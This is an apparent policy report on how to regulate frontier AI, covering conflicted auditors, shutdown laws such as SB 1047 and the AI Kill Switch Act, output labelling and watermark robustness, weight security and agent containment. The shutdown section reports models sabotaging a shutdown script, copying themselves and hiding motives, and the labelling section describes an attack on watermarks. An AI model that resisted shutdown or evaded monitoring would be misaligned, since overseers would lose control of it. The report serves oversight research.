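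A developer would not need a favourable report from the verifier to release a model. Under the procedure in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), if the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

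These powers go further than those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but they still would not cover many cases. For example, if the verifier found a serious weakness that did not amount to a "present or impending" risk, the developer could release the model while it argued about corrections.

In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Under her version, developers would also face audits and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

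### When the examined firm pays its examiner

Under all of these laws and the federal bill, the developer hires its own examiner. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, as does California for designated verifiers, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the client. A small market makes the problem worse. If three verifiers had five developers as clients between them, each developer would on average provide 60 percent of its verifier's income. A verifier that lost a client by being strict might go out of business.

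Examiners can also depend on developers for access and equipment. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reproduces a report that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This arrangement suggests that a small organisation may struggle to investigate a frontier developer without that developer's help, though it is not evidence that METR's findings were biased.

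The best evidence on whether such conflicts distort results comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the other 240 kept the existing one.

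Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by around a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

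The experiment is unusually strong evidence that the way firms hire and pay auditors can corrupt an audit, and that different incentives can largely fix the problem. Because the reforms were introduced together, it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat visits. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. An engineer can check whether an auditor lied by taking a second reading from the chimney, but two honest experts could disagree about whether Aldermoor's safety framework is adequate, so a conflicting second opinion would not prove dishonesty.

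### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification goes further than letting a company choose its examiner, because the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX under this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

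In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong data. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the extension. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

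The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the people doing the delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbids companies to interfere with them. The law also restricts delegation of decisions about critical safety features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

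The FAA had delegated work for decades while American airline accidents became very rare, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation always fails. None of the AI laws would let a developer's own staff act as its official examiners. The more relevant warning is that FAA officials had delegated so much that they no longer understood the most important part of the design. An AI regulator could similarly lose its understanding of the models if it only reads verifiers' reports and never examines a model itself.

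### Comparing the remedies with the laws

The Gujarat reforms, and penalties for poor examiners, give a fair test of how well the new laws deal with the conflict of interest.

| Remedy | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, developer chooses | No, developer chooses | No, developer chooses |
| Payment from a common fund | No | No | No |
| Random repeat examinations | Not required | Not required | Not required, but regulations might add them |
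| Penalty for a poor examination | Loss of designation or registration | None in the audit provisions | Loss of licence |

Random assignment would be fairly simple to add. The state could keep a list of qualified verifiers, exclude any with a conflict of interest and draw one for each developer. Even a draw from three names would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with another contract, though the developer could still reward an individual auditor with a job. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for work with a client during the audit, but legislators dropped an earlier ban on joining the client within 12 months of the audit.

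New York's law already makes large developers share the costs of its regulator. A legislature could pool fees for audits in the same way and have officials pay the auditors. Each developer would still bear part of the cost, but could not threaten to stop paying an auditor that had criticised it.

Officials would not need to repeat a verifier's assessments often. If they repeated one in five of its half-yearly assessments, chosen at random, a verifier that falsified six in a row would have a 74 percent chance of having at least one repeated. Officials would get the clearest results by repeating work with a definite answer, such as running a dangerous-capability test again or trying to break into the server that holds the weights. American financial auditing has a similar safeguard. Companies still hire their own auditors, but since the Enron scandal a separate board has inspected the largest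 audit firms every year and reviewed samples of their work.

Legal liability for careless verifiers is harder to design. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft would have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The official summary of the July bill does not list immunity among the bill's provisions. Immunity could attract more firms to a new market, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. But even with full liability, a small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe that caused $1 billion of damage. Knowing it would go bankrupt, it might take little more care than if the law had capped its liability at an amount it could insure. The threat of losing its licence may be the stronger incentive for a firm with no other business.

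The early version of SB 813 shows that liability rules can also make the conflict worse. A certificate that protects a developer in court is useful even if the examination was poor, so developers would have had more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final wording reduces that danger by letting a court consider how much weight an audit deserves.

Officials can identify a bad audit only if they know what a good one includes. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI does not yet have standards as established as those for company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four levels of assurance based on how much an audit can establish. The lowest covers particular systems over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous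 verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

A scale like this would make audits easier to compare. An auditor who spends two weeks reading documents at Aldermoor's office, without taking notes, cannot offer the same assurance as one with continuous access to its systems, though both could describe the company as compliant. The FRONTIER Act's access rules would support a more thorough examination than Illinois's. Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, while asking for further improvements. Illinois could make its audits more informative, without changing who pays for them, by requiring each report to state its level of assurance.

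## Technical requirements written into law

Auditors, verifiers and certifiers need criteria for assessing a developer or a model. A legislature can supply them by writing into law what a model, or the system around it, must have or do. New York's and California's frontier laws set few such requirements, because they mostly let developers choose their own methods and require them to describe what they chose. Legislators have tried to be more specific about shutting models down and labelling their output, but have mostly stayed vague about protecting model weights.

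### Design, performance and process rules

Suppose a legislature wants to be sure that Aldermoor can stop Heron in an emergency. It could write the duty in three ways.

A *design rule* requires a particular feature. For example, every data centre that runs Heron must have a control that disconnects the model from its users. An inspector can quickly check that the control is there and connects to the right machines, and the two sides will rarely disagree about the result. But the control could still fail, or Aldermoor could start running Heron somewhere the control does not reach.

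A *performance rule* requires a result. For example, it might require Heron to stop answering all users within five minutes of an order. The inspector gives the order and times the response. Aldermoor can use any method that works, including one developed after the law passed. However, the rule is only as reliable as its test, and a drill on a quiet Sunday may not resemble a real emergency.

A *process rule* requires a company to follow a procedure. Aldermoor might have to rehearse a shutdown every three months, record what went wrong and correct it. The inspector reads the records and questions the staff. This is a technical requirement only in a loose sense, because it governs the company's conduct, but statutes often combine it with the other two types. Process rules suit problems for which nobody can yet specify a good result. Their weakness is that a company can keep thorough records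 of a rehearsal it carried out badly.

Any of these rules can be precise or vague. "Stop within five minutes" and "provide adequate cybersecurity" are both performance rules. An inspector can check the first with a clock, but compliance with the second depends on what counts as "adequate", which is open to dispute.

### Where the detail sits

The five-minute limit could appear in a statute, an agency rule, or a technical standard written by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization.

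A statute has the most authority and is usually the hardest to change, since an amendment must go back through the legislature. Legislators can act quickly under pressure from a deadline, as they did with the EU's 2026 Omnibus, which took about eight months from proposal to law. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Standards bodies can revise a document without a vote by politicians, but they are not always faster, and the European standards for high-risk AI were late.

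A standard is voluntary unless the law gives it some effect. If a statute requires compliance with one named edition, its technical details are as hard to change as the statute. If it requires compliance with the latest edition, the standards body can change a legal duty without asking the legislature.

### Broad principles or specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for deciding how detailed requirements should be and who should write them. Its scale runs from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe exact behaviour, such as using a particular training method or testing protocol. Principles last longer and leave developers free to invent better methods, but they take more work to enforce because officials must judge each case. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it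 clear to developers what is required, but they go out of date and encourage developers to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

How specific a law's wording can sensibly be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' interests match the public's. Poor understanding of the risk favours principles, while conflicting interests between companies and the public favour rules, or principles with close supervision. The legislature then decides who should fill in the detail by asking which body has the expertise, which can update the text most easily, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether anyone can oversee the chosen body.

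Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices that the British government published in 2023. They thought the law could already be quite specific about what developers must report, and plausibly about identifiers for AI-made content. They would keep the law abstract on dangerous-capability testing, training data and preventing misuse, because best practice hardly existed. They placed security between these two groups. They stress that all these placements are rough.

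Overall, like *Certified Safe*, they recommend beginning mostly with principles and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, they say, regulators should closely supervise how developers interpret the principles, and urgently build up their own expertise. Supervision might involve a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument that *Certified Safe* suggests, or even officials based permanently in developers' offices.

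Schuett and colleagues state that their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise, that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with uncertainty. The first assumption may undermine the second, because an official who knows too little to write a good security rule may also know too little to judge Aldermoor's security, just as an inexpert official cannot judge a private verifier. A legislature that adopts the principles without the supervision gets the weaker part of the proposal. New York has come close to this, since developers there write their own frameworks and DIGIT has no express power to inspect them.

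### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required Aldermoor, before it began training Heron, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model itself, and every copy or modified version that Aldermoor controlled. Including training matters because a model can cause trouble before anyone outside the company uses it.

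The bill did not define "promptly" or set a time limit, so its shutdown requirement was a performance rule with no number. It was attached to a process rule, under which the company would have had to write a safety protocol describing in detail when it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted copy. Aldermoor would have made the shutdown decision itself. The attorney general could have sued over a breach, but the shutdown provisions gave no official a way to shut the model down directly. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

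An earlier version of the bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This would help if the developer's own switch failed or the developer refused to use it, but would add nothing if the developer owned the cluster.

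Schuett and colleagues would probably approve of the bill's structure, because it stated the required result and left the method to the developer. The bill was weaker on supervision, because a regulator could reasonably have read "promptly" as ten seconds or two hours, and nobody would have known which reading was correct until a dispute reached court.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal AI shutdown bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

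The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer an AI system to others, for instance through a website, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also be worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A company with $600 million in revenue would therefore be exempt if only $450 million of it came from the system. If cloud prices halved, computing power worth $150 million today would be worth $75 million, and the system might no longer be covered. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using the price at the start of training.

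A covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run. The Department of Homeland Security would turn these requirements into a binding rule within 90 days of enactment and issue a new rule every year. The department would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the model down, disable one ability or switch customers to an earlier version. This seems sensible, because a sudden shutdown could itself do harm if a hospital or power company depended on Heron.

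A bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill requires the secretary to find that a "covered incident" has already occurred, so a credible warning is not enough. The incident also need not be catastrophic. It can be 10 deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended, or a model hiding an action from a monitoring system, or a model pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. A secretary could find examples of the last kind quite often. The main limit is that the action ordered must be proportionate.

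Aldermoor would have to obey an order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and tell users. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during that process. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. Aldermoor could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

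The bill has two practical gaps. First, it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the event that prompted the bill might not have triggered its emergency power. Second, the bill exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Read literally, this means Aldermoor's switch could fail on the day of an emergency without a violation if the company repaired it within that time.

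Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, raises a broader objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks developers would do only what the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also doubts that officials could use the power fast enough and expects them to misuse it. His first point is a good reason not to treat compliance as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to have no minimum requirement, unless developers would have built something better without one, and the bill leaves them free to exceed the minimum.

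### Testing a shutdown

The bill requires officials to use an audit, an inspection or an analysis of the system's records to verify that a company has carried out an order. It does not expressly require a rehearsal beforehand, without which the first real test of the switch would come in an emergency, but the secretary's yearly rule might add this requirement.

A useful test would begin with an unannounced shutdown order. Inspectors would then try to reach Heron by every route, including the chatbot, the connections that other firms' software uses, cloud partners and Aldermoor's internal tools. They would record when the last route stopped working and check that nobody could restart the model without authority. To avoid cutting off real customers, they could shut down one region at a time, though this would not show that everything stops together.

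Full coverage is hard to achieve even when each control is very reliable. If Heron runs in 40 places, and the control in each has a 99 percent chance of working independently of the others, the chance that all 40 stop is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. Heron would keep running somewhere in about a third of emergencies.

A model might also interfere with a shutdown. Semafor notes that capable models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have caught models trying all three. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The script was on the computer where the model was working, so the result does not show that o3 could have stopped its developer from cutting off a data centre. It does suggest that the control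 must sit where the model has no permission to change it, and inspectors can check whether it does.

### Copies that no order reaches

SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer", and the federal bill covers companies that provide access to a system they operate. A shutdown order, like a recall, cannot stop people from running weights they have downloaded or stolen, because they can do so without Aldermoor. The company could write software that checks for permission before running Heron, but anyone with the weights could use other software.

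An order could still apply to a large business that runs its own copy, if that business itself met the bill's tests. It would not stop a small company, a private user or a foreign government. Under the bill, the department must consider how developers make weights available when it revises who is covered. If it used that power to require publishers to be able to shut down every copy, no publisher could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models. A legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly, because it would do considerable harm to outside research.

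### Three ways to mark AI output

Unlike shutdown laws, which apply to the machines that run a model, labelling laws apply to the model's output. A developer can mark output in three main ways.

A *visible label* is text, a symbol or a sound that people notice, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. *Metadata* is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the name of the tool that made it. The standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, requires the tool to sign this information cryptographically so that software can detect a forged or altered record. Metadata can be lost unintentionally because many websites discard it when they process an upload.

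A *statistical watermark* is a pattern in the content itself that people do not notice but a detector can find. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two lists before choosing each one, and slightly favours the "green" list. If each list contains half of the words, ordinary text should be about half green. The detector counts the green words, G, among the total, T, and calculates

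z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

A passage of 200 words with 140 green ones scores about 5.7. Ordinary text would score that high by chance less than once in ten million passages. A 50-word passage with 35 green ones has the same proportion but scores only 2.8, which ordinary text would reach by chance about once in 300 passages. A website that used 2.8 as its cut-off to check a million human-written comments of that length would wrongly flag about 3,300. Text detectors are therefore much more reliable on long passages. Image watermarks spread a pattern across many pixels, so each image gives the detector more data.

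### Labelling laws in China, the EU and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory national standard. Of the three regimes, they are the closest to a pure design rule. Services must add visible labels to output that could mislead the public, and must put metadata in the file that identifies it as AI-made and names the provider. The standard requires lettering on an image to be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side, and a label at the start of a video to last at least two seconds. An inspector can check these requirements with only a sample of output.

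Chinese platforms must also check the metadata of what people upload. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only traces of AI generation. Users can ask a provider for a version without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The measures encourage statistical watermarks but do not require them.

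Article 50 of the EU AI Act is mainly a performance rule. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way so that they can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, as must publishers of some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026, though the Omnibus gave generators already on the market a few more months to start marking output. In December 2025 the Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, under which providers would combine several methods because no single one was good enough.

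California's Senate Bill 942, signed in 2024, covers AI generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment in October 2025 moved its start to 2 August 2026. Providers must offer users a visible label and embed a hidden disclosure containing the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that detects these marks in content their own systems generated. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text.

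| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Required where output could mislead | Required for deepfakes and some text | Provider must offer it |
| Hidden mark | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Required, method left open | Required, with prescribed contents |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where the detail sits | Compulsory standard | Voluntary code and future standards | Mostly the statute |

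### How well the marks work

Recent measurements suggest that visible labels often do not reach viewers and that determined people can defeat hidden marks. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, uploaded 516 AI-made posts to large platforms and found that only about 30 percent were correctly labeled. The platforms had mostly promised such labels voluntarily, so the result does not measure compliance with a legal duty.

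A missing label proves little about whether a picture is authentic. If half of the pictures on a website are AI-made and 30 percent of those have labels, then 85 of every 100 pictures have no label. Of those 85, 35 are AI-made, or 41 percent, so a reader who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would often be wrong.

Hidden watermarks withstand ordinary handling better than deliberate attacks. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked leading image watermarks, and the best detection rate afterward was 43 percent. A law that requires robust watermarks "as far as technically feasible" may therefore require much less than the word "robust" suggests.

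Detecting unmarked AI content is not an easy substitute for marking it. In January 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, gave three chatbots videos from OpenAI's generator Sora with no visible mark. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-made 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. Chatbots are not specialist detectors, but many people use them that way. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and similar tools, and favoured linking signed metadata to a watermark so that each backs up the other.

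These results mostly support Schuett and colleagues, who thought labelling duties could be rather specific because the field could borrow existing standards such as C2PA's, but warned that watermarks were unreliable. China could specify lettering and metadata in detail because the methods are settled and inspectors can check them. No legislature could responsibly require one particular watermarking method while published attacks keep defeating the leading ones. The EU's open wording suits watermarks better, but until a code or standard sets a test, providers cannot know what detection rate is good enough.

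All three laws work best on companies that run a service. Someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home can often leave out the marks, and fraudsters have good reason to do so. Labelling therefore helps honest users and platforms much more than it hinders criminals.

### Protecting weights and containing agents

The frontier laws in California and New York require a large developer to describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights, but they do not specify how strong the protection must be. If Aldermoor promised little more than passwords in its framework, an inspector could check whether the company did what it promised and find no breach.

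SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring "reasonable" protections appropriate to the risk, including from *advanced persistent threats*, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the equipment that holds them. Its code of practice calls for signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop and lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, though they may substitute others that achieve the same objective. A regulator could enforce these duties against an obviously careless company, but none of them sets a specific level of security.

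A law could set a fixed level of security for model weights. The RAND scale runs from level 1, which defends against amateurs, to level 5, which defends against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 is meant to withstand organised criminals and disloyal employees. Such a law might require level 3 for every model above a compute threshold, and a higher level for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would check for particular defences and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. If the specialists failed, that would be encouraging but limited evidence of security, because a small team working for two weeks on a modest budget cannot do everything a foreign intelligence service could do in two years.

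A US export-control rule issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025 would have given some operators of overseas data centres easier access to advanced chips if they met a published federal security baseline. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so the rule provides little evidence about whether a fixed baseline works.

Schuett and colleagues put security in the middle of their scale. AI-specific attacks and defences are still changing, but national security agencies know a lot about protecting valuable files, and experts have already written fairly detailed guidance. By that reasoning, laws that only require developers to describe their security are too vague. Legislators could at least require developers to state their level on a common security scale, so that officials could compare them.

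*Containment* means restricting what an AI agent can reach, so that it stays within the systems its operator has chosen. There is even less law on containment than on weights, despite several escapes in 2026. New York requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company, and the AI Kill Switch Act would treat an agent's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident. Neither specifies how strong the barriers must be. WLRN describes another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September 2026. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions fall within accepted uses.

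Guidelines are a reasonable start, because the right barriers depend on what an agent is for. An agent that books flights needs the internet, while one that practises hacking in a test should not have it. A precise rule looks feasible now for agents that practise hacking. The developer would have to block every outside connection by default, and inspectors would check the barrier by trying to send data out. An ordinary program can do much of this testing, though it would not find every weakness that a highly capable agent might exploit.

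### Whether statutes freeze methods

The main objection to technical requirements is that developers must keep following the method written into the statute even after a better one appears. In 2023, the usual way to train models to refuse dangerous requests was to use human ratings of their answers, and a law passed that year might have required every developer to do this. A year later, Schuett and colleagues noted that newer methods, which act on a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour, might be more effective. Under such a law, developers would still have had to spend effort on the old technique, even if it no longer helped.

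The history of nuclear power in the United States supports the objection. Regulators began with specific requirements for reactors, which companies found very burdensome and which did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. But nuclear regulators started with more expertise than industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than industry, which makes early detailed rules riskier and also makes it harder to supervise companies under broad principles.

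Defenders of technical requirements reply that a statute can state an outcome and leave the method to an agency or a standards body. This is persuasive when someone can measure the outcome. The rule "every route to the model must close within five minutes" would still make sense if Aldermoor replaced all its computers. The approach works less well for "the model must not create an unacceptable risk", which has no agreed test. A developer would have to wait for an agency or a court to explain the duty, perhaps after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

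Large developers can usually cope with that uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assume. A company that has only just crossed a coverage threshold may not, and may copy whatever the largest developers do. Uncertainty can also weaken enforcement. If a statute's only standard is "reasonable", a penalty case depends on competing expert testimony, and the developer will probably have more experts.

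Delegation also has limits. Officials can miss deadlines or give in to lobbying, and large companies can dominate a standards committee because they can spare the staff. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading, although Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to fill in details. The AI Kill Switch Act does this for its definitions and its shutdown rule, but the first binding rule would be due 90 days before the voluntary standards that could explain how to comply.

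A shutdown law could better divide its requirements among a statute, an agency and a technical standard. The statute would require a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model that it controls, and to prove this in regular drills. The agency would set the time limit for a shutdown and review it each year, and the standard would describe how to run the drills. If the agency missed a review, the old limit would stay in force.

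## Enforcement burden and information gained compared

Registers, certificates and shutdown drills all need people to check them, but they differ greatly in how much checking they require and how much officials learn from it. The table compares three options: a register with occasional audits, certification of every model before release, and a single technical requirement that inspectors test.

| | Register | Certification before release | Technical requirement |
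|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the developer | A few days of filing facts it mostly has | Months of tests, argument and security reviews | Building and maintaining one feature |
| Work for the regulator | Checking forms, with a few audits | Examining every model | Visiting companies and testing the feature |
| Expertise needed | Mostly administrative, technical for audits | Specialists in each danger and in security | Engineers who understand the feature |
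| What the regulator learns, and when | Basic facts about many models, usually just before release | How one model performs on specific dangers, before release | Whether the feature works, on the day of the test |
| How a breach comes to light | Customers or employees notice a missing entry, audits find false ones | An uncertified release is obvious, cheating in tests is not | Inspection, complaint or accident |
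| Cost of a mistake | Needless paperwork, or a model that officials never hear about | Delay for a safe model, or official approval for a dangerous one | Money spent on a useless feature, or reliance on one that fails |

Officials learn the most about a single model through certification, while a register gives them a little information about many models. That information can be useful even if it is only an address. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company has to name an agent when it registers as a corporation, and that a lawsuit or enforcement case begins with the delivery of legal papers to that agent.

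The regulator's workload depends heavily on how breaches are discovered. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. Officials could identify these companies without questioning them, because anyone can check whether a summary has been published. The other set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Weak and strong security systems look much the same from outside, so the office has to ask providers about them and then judge whether the answers are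 credible.

The EU also relies on other people to notice breaches. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint form for the public, a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These channels cost little to run and could bring in facts that no form covers, but officials cannot count on receiving them.

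### Two tests of feasibility

Guha and colleagues propose two tests for any AI rule. A rule is *technically feasible* if engineers have agreed methods for complying with it. It is *institutionally feasible* if the government has the capacity to develop the rule and enforce it effectively. They mostly leave aside whether Congress would pass a given rule into law.

A rule can fail the technical test in several ways. The technology may not exist, or experts may dispute that it works, as they do with watermarks for text. People may disagree about what the rule's words mean. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions, and researchers have proved that a model generally cannot satisfy certain combinations of them. Methods may exist but damage something else the law protects, as when stronger privacy protection makes it harder to reduce discrimination.

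A security requirement can be impossible to meet. When RAND published its five-level security scale in 2024, its researchers thought level 5 was not yet achievable. A statute passed that year requiring level 5 for every frontier model would have amounted to a ban on training them.

A simple register is technically feasible, since Aldermoor knows its own address, parameters and training compute. Registration becomes technically harder if the duty to register depends on dangerous capabilities. Almost any agency can keep a list, but checking the entries and pursuing offenders takes skill and persistence, as American clinical trial reporting showed.

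Certification has trouble with both tests. Developers and officials lack agreed methods for showing that a model is safe, and before the first developer applies, the agency needs enough specialists to judge each application. Whether a technical requirement passes depends on its content. A duty to shut down a model, for example, is feasible for copies on the developer's own servers but not for copies that others have downloaded.

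The result of the institutional test is more favourable now than in 2023, when Guha and colleagues wrote that no American agency was well placed to audit AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now works with several leading developers, though only by agreement, and the EU can compel access to models.

Passing both tests does not make a rule worthwhile. New York's disclosure statement would probably pass, but partly because it asks for so little.

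### An invented staffing example

Suppose a country has 8 frontier developers that together release 40 models a year, and an official works 220 days a year. The table gives invented workloads for a register, certification, and regular inspections of the developers.

| Method | Assumed work | Staff-days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 2 days for each of 40 entries, 30 days for each of 4 audits | 200 | About 1 |
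| Certification | 300 days for each of 40 models | 12,000 | About 55 |
| Inspection | 2 visits a year to each of 8 developers, 25 days a visit | 400 | About 2 |

The figure of 40 models is plausible. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 40 during 2027, although a national regulator would not cover all of them.

The number of staff needed for certification is the number of models multiplied by the days spent on each, divided by 220. Legislators can forecast the number of models and reduce it by raising the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same forecast rises by only 23 models in 2027, which would need about 31 people.

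Much less is known about how long an examination should take. If officials only repeated some of the developer's tests, 50 days per model might be enough, and the agency would need 9 people. If they designed their own tests and searched hard for hidden abilities, each model might take 1,000 days, and the agency would need 182 people. The staffing estimate therefore depends most on the days spent per model, and no government has yet examined enough frontier models for release to know the right figure.

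The other two methods are less sensitive. If officials audited all 40 register entries instead of 4, they would need about 6 people. If each inspection took 100 days instead of 25, they would need about 7. Both teams would still be far smaller than the certifying agency in the original example.

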